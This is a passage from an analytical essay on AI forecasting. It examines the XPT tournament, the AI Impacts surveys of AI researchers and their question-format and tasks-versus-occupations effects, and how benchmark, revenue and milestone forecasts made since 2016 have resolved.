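The XPT's short-range questions have so far not shown whose long-range forecasts to believe, although its designers hoped they would. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

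This follows largely from the two groups' scores. Experts gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, but the groups were equally accurate, so a correlation could appear only if accuracy and worry went together within each group. Accuracy on the four AI results alone would probably have correlated with worry, since the experts were both more accurate on those and more worried. But that correlation would rest mostly on one surprise about language models.

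We can use short-range accuracy to decide whom to believe about extinction only if several things are true. One is that 38 questions measure a lasting skill. But at the correlation of 0.1 used earlier for illustration, they carry only about as much information as eight independent questions. Someone who expected fast AI progress and little else could look skilled across all the AI questions and still be wrong about the next surprise.

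A noisy measure of skill also hides real relationships. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of AI risk is 0.3, and that only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill, with the rest being luck. The correlation we should expect to see is

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.16.$$

With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, and a correlation must reach about 0.15 to count as significant. A study of this size would therefore fail to detect the true relationship nearly half the time. The 0.3 and the 30% are invented, but they aren't extreme. The same calculation applies if more skilled forecasters give higher estimates, so a result near zero is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

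Skill would also have to carry over from questions about the next three years to questions about the next eighty. In the 25-year study, the nuclear experts as a group beat the non-experts at both ten and 25 years. This is mildly encouraging, but those forecasts all concerned the same countries and the same kind of event. Moving from forecasting benchmark scores to forecasting human extinction is a much larger change.

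Finally, short-range results can favor one side of a disagreement about 2100 only if the two sides make different short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the short-range forecasts were roughly the same. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long range. In the smaller collaboration, the two sides also disagreed mainly about what happens after very powerful AI arrives. A gold medal at the Olympiad provides hardly any evidence about that, although it is evidence about whether such AI is coming.

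Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people made extreme long-range forecasts because they looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. This may be true, but someone can also sincerely think that AI will be safe for decades and dangerous afterwards, and we can't tell from the forecasts alone whether they reflect bias or such a view. The same bias could also explain extremely low forecasts.

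If accuracy did carry over completely, a reader who trusts both groups equally would start with an AI extinction risk of about 1.7%, the average of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The Olympiad result favored the experts by 3.7 to 1, so she would then give them 79% of her trust, and her estimate would rise to about 2.4%. Even under this generous assumption, one of the tournament's biggest surprises would change her estimate by less than a percentage point. If she instead used all 38 questions, on which the groups tied, her estimate would stay at about 1.7%.

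The missing correlation removes a popular argument for believing the low estimates, which is that superforecasters gave them. Superforecasters got their name for accuracy on other questions, and on these 38 they were no more accurate than the experts. But the missing correlation is not evidence that the two groups' estimates are equally good, and it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for the long run.

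### The questions for 2030

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. Tests on unlikely events generally have this weakness, because the outcome both sides expect is weak evidence about which side is right.

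The question also depends on the judgment of one man, who may have his own definition of AGI. Other questions use official statistics, including US spending on computer research, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, and labor-force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These questions are easier to resolve, and they measure AI's effects on the economy, which short-range benchmark questions did not. But many other things affect employment and spending, so even a large forecasting error might not reveal much about the forecaster's understanding of AI.

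The remaining questions cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, nuclear weapons and epidemics. Both groups expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the true number can't reveal much difference in accuracy between the groups, although it may still reveal differences between individuals.

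The Institute plans to use these results to test whether people who were accurate up to 2025 are also accurate over five to eight years, and whether the best forecasters at that range hold different views on extinction. The accuracy test is more useful for now because researchers can score both the shorter-range and the longer-range forecasts. If the forecasters who did best on the first 38 questions do no better than the others in 2030, there will be little reason to trust their skill for 2100. Even if they do better, that will show only that their skill lasted eight years, and the extinction forecasts run for another seventy years after 2030.

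## What surveys of AI researchers show

The XPT's experts signed up for months of debate, and many of them already worried about human extinction. A survey takes about fifteen minutes, so it can reach thousands of researchers with no special interest in the subject. But respondents get no feedback, and most surveys don't pay them for being right. People usually quote the year by which the researchers as a group give human-level AI a 50% chance. In the longest-running series, that year moved from 2061 to 2042 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Wording the question differently also moves it by decades.

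### Six surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups, including the hundred most cited AI authors and people at a conference on AGI, by what year there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most cited authors.

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than picking groups. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2025) reported the 2023 results. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results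 until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey and changed the definition of HLMI to cover almost all economically relevant tasks instead of every task. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' page on its second survey round, therefore warns against comparing much of their data directly with data from the other surveys.

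| Survey, by year of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Only the four AI Impacts rows use the same definition. The 2040 in the first row is for an easier target and comes from a different kind of sample, so the last column doesn't show that researchers became much more pessimistic about AI after 2013 and then changed their minds.

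### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts asks every question about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. In the fixed-years format, the other half give the chance that the milestone will arrive by each of three dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

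Both formats measure the same beliefs. If a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. Each researcher answers in only one format, so the survey can't test whether any one person is consistent. But AI Impacts assigns the formats at random, so the answers from the two halves of the sample should agree apart from chance.

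Researchers asked for dates gave different forecasts from those asked for probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from 2023. Among researchers who named dates, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. The middle column below shows the probabilities these answers imply if they are treated as one person's and joined by straight lines. The last column shows the median answers of the researchers who gave probabilities directly.

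| HLMI within | Implied by the dates people named | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 77% | 50% |

The gap is just as large after AI Impacts' full calculation. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

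One question format produces later forecasts than the other, but not proportionally wider ones. The 10% and 50% points are 5 and 20 years away in one format and 10 and 40 in the other, so the 50% point is four times as far away as the 10% point in both. In laboratory experiments, people give ranges that are too narrow when they state them themselves, and do better when they judge a range that someone else supplies. That can't be the main cause of the difference between the formats, because the ranges have the same proportional width. People who choose between "by then" and "not by then" are also pulled towards an even split, but that can't be the cause either, because it would raise a stated 10% or 30%.

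The effect is also large for narrower questions. Half of the researchers asked for a probability gave machines at least a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. For some milestones, however, the effect disappears or reverses. Levermore (2023) compared forecasts for ten tasks from the 2016 survey and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

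*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public on when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public gave 30% and 60%. The median probability that such systems will never exist was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. The public therefore gave a higher probability to both an early arrival and no arrival. A survey that reported only the year by which respondents put the chance at 50% would not show this pattern.

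### How thousands of answers become one curve

To combine the formats, AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable numbers. Then it averages the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, the published curve for $n$ people is

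$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI by 2047 a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the headline would be 2047, although none of the three thinks that HLMI is as likely as not by then.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so fitting one changes some respondents' answers. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He refitted the answers with curves that match all three points exactly, and the combined result hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on an average of so many responses.

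How the curves are combined matters more. Averaging people's years instead of their probabilities works badly because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 784,000 years, and the median was 70. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For every milestone he examined, this makes the forecast look more certain, with low probabilities for early years and high ones for late years. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better. A mean lets a minority of respondents keep the curve away from 0% and 100%, which is useful if the minority may be right.

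### Tasks against occupations

The AI Impacts surveys contain another experiment, with a much larger effect. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which is about tasks, and others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It's hard to name an occupation such machines couldn't do, so HLMI seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL). Anyone who accepts this should think FAOL by a given year is at least as likely as HLMI by that year. If every researcher's beliefs followed this rule, the averages would too, even though different people answered the two questions. Yet the average probability by 2047 was 50% for HLMI and a little under 20% for FAOL.

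In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentator asks whether the researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations, which probably few of them do. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the answers surprising and don't know the cause, but they list several ways the questions differ.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, but this condition can't account for much of the gap. If the averages were one person's beliefs, she would have to put the probability of a major disruption by 2047 above 60% for the condition alone to explain the drop from 50% to under 20%.

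The lead-in may matter more. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then suggest an occupation that machines would take over among the last. Their suggestions were most often computer and mathematical jobs, the category that includes their own. Naming a hard case makes it vivid, much as naming specific causes of death made death from natural causes seem more common in Tversky and Koehler's experiments. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the FAOL group the question without the lead-in.

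Respondents may also understand the questions differently. "Every task" can suggest work at a computer, while "every occupation" can suggest jobs like plumbing and nursing. Both questions ask what will be feasible, but some respondents may instead imagine when the last workers will lose their jobs, which would be much later. If so, the researchers aren't contradicting themselves, but readers would be wrong to treat 2116 as their forecast of what machines will be able to do.

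The gap between the date formats is incoherence, because "a 50% chance by 2043" means the same thing whether the survey supplies the year and asks for the probability or supplies the probability and asks for the year. The gap between tasks and occupations is probably due partly to incoherence and partly to respondents interpreting the questions differently, and the data can't separate the two.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combines the answers with equal weight:

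| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He recalculates the FAOL year as 2110 instead of 2116. The 80% date in the last row is earlier than both dates above it, which shows how much switching from the mean to the median changes the results.

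Whether to combine the two dates depends on why they differ. If the gap is only a framing effect, an average is a sensible compromise. If people read "occupations" as a question about adoption, the combined date of 2073 doesn't answer either question. Adamczewski's practical reason for wanting one figure is that people quote the earlier HLMI date anyway. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

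In the 2024 survey, the HLMI year was 2042 and the FAOL year was 2098. The gap between them has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still about three times the 18 years between the 2024 survey and the HLMI year.

### Disagreement and movement

A single year also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of this spread comes from mixing questions and formats, but it is nearly as wide among people who answered the same question in the same format. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of researchers gave 4% or less and 15% gave 75% or more.

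Researchers are polarized on when full automation of labor (FAOL) will happen. The probabilities they give for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. An average close to 50% around that time mostly reflects the relative size of the two groups, and hardly any researchers give a probability near 50% themselves.

AI researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

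Changes over time are easier to interpret than the level, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so any bias in the HLMI question would mostly cancel out in a comparison between years. The 50% year moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, by thirteen in the next year and by another five in 2024. The thirteen-year jump followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date formats don't explain the jump, since even the later of the two formats in 2023 gave a shorter wait (34 years) than both formats combined had given in 2022 (37 years). According to Grace and colleagues, the four venues added in 2023 don't explain it either. Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of poor calibration, but these could also be a response to a year of surprising news.

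The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The 50% year for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers work out their HLMI date from their forecasts for narrower tasks. They may have a general feeling about how fast the field is moving, which may affect their HLMI answers most.

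### Who answers

Between 85% and 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its last two surveys didn't take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objects that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", that the organizers pay participants, and that about 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that can't include people with a professional interest in the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

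This answers the objection about risk well, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are biased. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Even if nearly everyone invited had studied there, correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date less than two years earlier.

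Staff at the leading AI companies could matter more. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey probably underrepresents them because they have published less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more skeptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. A sample with more company staff would therefore probably give earlier dates. It is unclear whether those dates would be more accurate, because company staff see unreleased systems but also have careers and shares that depend on rapid progress.

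The median answer to the extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that concern doubled, because people answer such questions in round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, the share was 51% for the three versions together. The mean in 2024 was 18%, far above the median, because a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more.

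A different question can make the same profession look unconcerned. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still, when asked an open question, think first of disinformation. (That survey had a response rate of 4%.)

Definitions matter in the same way. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than beating every worker at every task for less money. Given this easier definition and the tiny sample, the result is not good evidence of a sudden shift from 2042.

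### Scoring the milestones from 2016

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but researchers have also forecast narrower tasks such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. Levermore scored 32 of these forecasts from the 2016 survey. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory that chose to do it could succeed in less than a year. He was writing six and a half years after the survey and allowed a year for building the system, so he checked what the median researcher had expected after five and a half years.

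He judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible. The experts' probabilities added up to about nine. To compute a Brier score, he rounded each probability to the nearest level that the survey had asked about, usually downwards:

| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if the experts had given dates 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had given dates 1.5 times closer. Levermore concludes that the forecasts were fairly good and that people should trust the experts' other dates slightly more.

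The differences are slight, and his rounding exaggerates them. If we instead draw straight lines between the experts' stated points, the scores are about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be feasible, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison shows that the experts' sense of which tasks would come first added little accuracy.

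To test whether the experts knew which areas would progress fastest, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, worse than the real ones, which he takes as slight evidence that the experts did know. But he shuffled them only once, and that score was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores as well as the real forecasts did.

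The match between nine expected and ten achieved also hides two large errors that canceled out, as the XPT experts' errors on AI and climate technology did. The experts expected progress too early in games and robotics, which included all four tasks that they thought at least as likely as not but that Levermore judged unmet: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. They expected it too late in language and coding, where most of the six successes they had thought unlikely occurred, such as writing good Python and answering open-ended questions.

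Levermore also cautions that his verdicts are partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number of tasks achieved runs from 7 to 15. He could count only what laboratories had made public. He had no other group's forecasts of the same tasks to compare with the researchers', and he found no evidence on whether accuracy in forecasting tasks carries over to forecasts of HLMI.

### The milestones in late 2026

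Since the summer of 2026, a stricter test of the 2016 forecasts has been possible. The median researcher gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so at least 14 of those should be feasible now. Levermore had already counted ten by February 2023. It is hard to deny that chatbots have since met some of the language tasks he marked as unmet, such as writing a high-school essay that would get high marks. The researchers probably pass this test, but it is lenient, because they would also pass if nearly all 28 tasks were feasible.

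They did much worse on the most distant dates. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 35 years, by 2051. By 2023 the forecast had fallen to less than ten years. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam exam when given a lot of computing time. The 2016 forecast seems to have been about 25 years too late.

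There has been less time to check the 2022 forecasts, but at least one soon looked too conservative. Researchers surveyed that summer thought it would take about three years before AI could answer open-ended questions well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Levermore marked the task as achieved three months later.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave each of three tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a famous artist's. By late 2026, programmers routinely leave work like the first two to coding agents, so those forecasts will probably prove right. The song is harder to judge because it depends on which listeners and which artist. One of the tasks the researchers expected to take longest was installing the wiring in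 a new house, at 17 years, and no robot is publicly known to do this yet.

In 2023, researchers forecast a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal within 22 years, by 2045. AI systems have already proved results that mathematicians had left open, so this date also looks much too late. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 22 years would mean about a 9% chance within three, so even well-calibrated forecasters should expect a few such surprises among 39 tasks. In 2026, only early arrivals can show up as errors in forecasts for 2045, so a list of the forecasts that have already failed will always make researchers' dates look too late.

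These checks can't yet show which HLMI date is more credible. The 2023 respondents who forecast tasks and those who forecast occupations came from the same population, so a good record on milestones would support 2047 and 2116 equally. The two date formats are easier to compare. In 2016, half of the researchers gave the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, and those ten years are now over. For a song that makes the top forty, their median answer was 27.5%, while the researchers who named a year put the 50% point at ten years. Scoring both groups on all 32 tasks would give the first direct evidence of which format is more accurate. That evidence would help decide whether the 17-year or the 34-year wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey deserves more weight.

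## AI forecasts that have resolved since 2021

Forecasts of test scores, company revenues and trial results take less judgment to resolve than the 2016 milestones did, and enough have resolved since 2021 to show which way people tend to err. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but they have often overestimated how much it would help people with practical work.

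### Mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley who describes the project in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on four benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Their forecasts for 2022 were the first to resolve:

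| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. AI did worse than expected only on the benchmark that measures how hard a model is to fool.

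The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. A model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers released the result on the day the question closed. If they had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected a score of 21% by June 2023, and the actual score was 69.6%.

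Forecasters may have put in less effort because the prizes were small, averaging about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score. They gave roughly a 75% chance that it would still be below the level Minerva reached in 2022.

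Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and both 2023 results fell well inside his ranges. He judged that the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking is rough because it covers only two benchmarks and because the XPT asked about 2024, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

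He also suggested that the XPT's experts may have beaten its superforecasters simply because the experts had heard about Minerva in time. In their initial forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, a threshold barely higher than Minerva's score. If the experts did know about Minerva, part of their advantage came from following the news in their field, which a generalist could also do.

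### Metaculus and the coin flip

Metaculus combines the forecasts of thousands of volunteers into a "community prediction". In 2023 a critic claimed that these predictions were "near chance" on yes-or-no questions about AI, citing a Brier score of 0.237. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

Metaculus replied that the critic's figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. The community forecast scored 0.207 across all 64 AI questions that had resolved. The site's second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. Metaculus calculated that the community would have scored worse than 0.207 by luck nearly a quarter of the time, even if its probabilities had been exactly right.

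So the data are compatible with perfect calibration, but with only 64 questions on related subjects, they are also compatible with fairly poor calibration. Answering 50% to every question is an easy baseline to beat. If no more than about 29% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who knew only that share and gave it as the answer to every question would have scored at least as well as the community. The critic was wrong to call the record close to a coin flip, but a score of 0.207 doesn't show much skill.

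Metaculus also scored 88 questions that asked for a number or date, by averaging the Brier score over every possible cutoff ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?"). The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. The site's second forecast did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103. One of the analysts explained that the community was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, so making its forecasts more extreme added to the error. This resembles the laboratory finding that people are much more overconfident when they state ranges than when they answer yes-or-no questions.

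### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most participants found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These people expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, so their errors are weak evidence about experts in general. But their forecasts are a good test of whether people with short timelines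 expect too much progress.

The last column below shows how often participants' 80% ranges contained the outcome:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
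| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen participants' reasons and found that many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. Participants also tended to stress how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores.

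The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because two errors canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of participants' 80% ranges contained the outcome, which is far better calibration than in most laboratory experiments. Only about a third of the participants gave usable ranges, and these were probably the more careful ones. The 906 ranges also cover only seven outcomes, all from the same year, so they are weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would be.

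#### Risk levels and an annulled question

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in four areas. For three of these, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same increase in model autonomy, and 30% for an increase from medium to high in risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Participants had doubted that chatbots could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons.

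On the remaining question, participants gave a median probability of 40% that the persuasion rating would rise. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the organizers annulled the question. OpenAI assigns all these ratings itself, so participants had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. A company can also change its framework for reasons unrelated to the risk being forecast.

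#### Revenue and public concern

Participants did worst on revenue, which was nearly twice their median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure they received, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The right figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. With that starting figure and the same expected growth of 3.4-fold, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

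They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make technology a leading public concern, but the share of Americans who named it the country's top problem stayed below 1%. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, which could easily be chance, so we can't tell from one year of benchmark scores which group to believe about HLMI. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think HLMI is decades away.

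### What LEAP's three groups expected

The table gives each LEAP group's median for three AI questions that are close to resolving or that events may have overtaken:

| LEAP question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Year AI reaches 8 hours on that measure | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 | Not reached by May 2026 |
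| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | Disputed claim of parity in July 2026 |

The first two rows use METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take human experts. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left. It was also slightly above the public's median. One more doubling would take the result past 6 hours, far above all three medians.

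The groups' answers about 8-hour tasks suggest that they expected progress to slow down. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, as the median expert forecast, means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. The superforecasters' 2028 is close to what their own short-range forecast implies. (Comparing medians in this way is only approximate.)

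People who follow the field closely have also underestimated time horizons. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post grading its author's mid-January predictions, reports that by early March the forecast for METR's 50% horizon at the end of the year already looked clearly too low.

In all three rows of the table, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress and the public the slowest. But in the 2022 XPT, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They may have learned from results like the Olympiad gold medal, though the two panels also had different members.

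### Has AI caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI systems that forecast real events. Half of its questions are about data series such as stock prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. At the time, superforecasters still had a modest lead on the benchmark. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would reach parity in about six months.

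Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The test of equal accuracy for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so it found no significant difference. The two may be equally good, or there may not be enough data to detect a difference.

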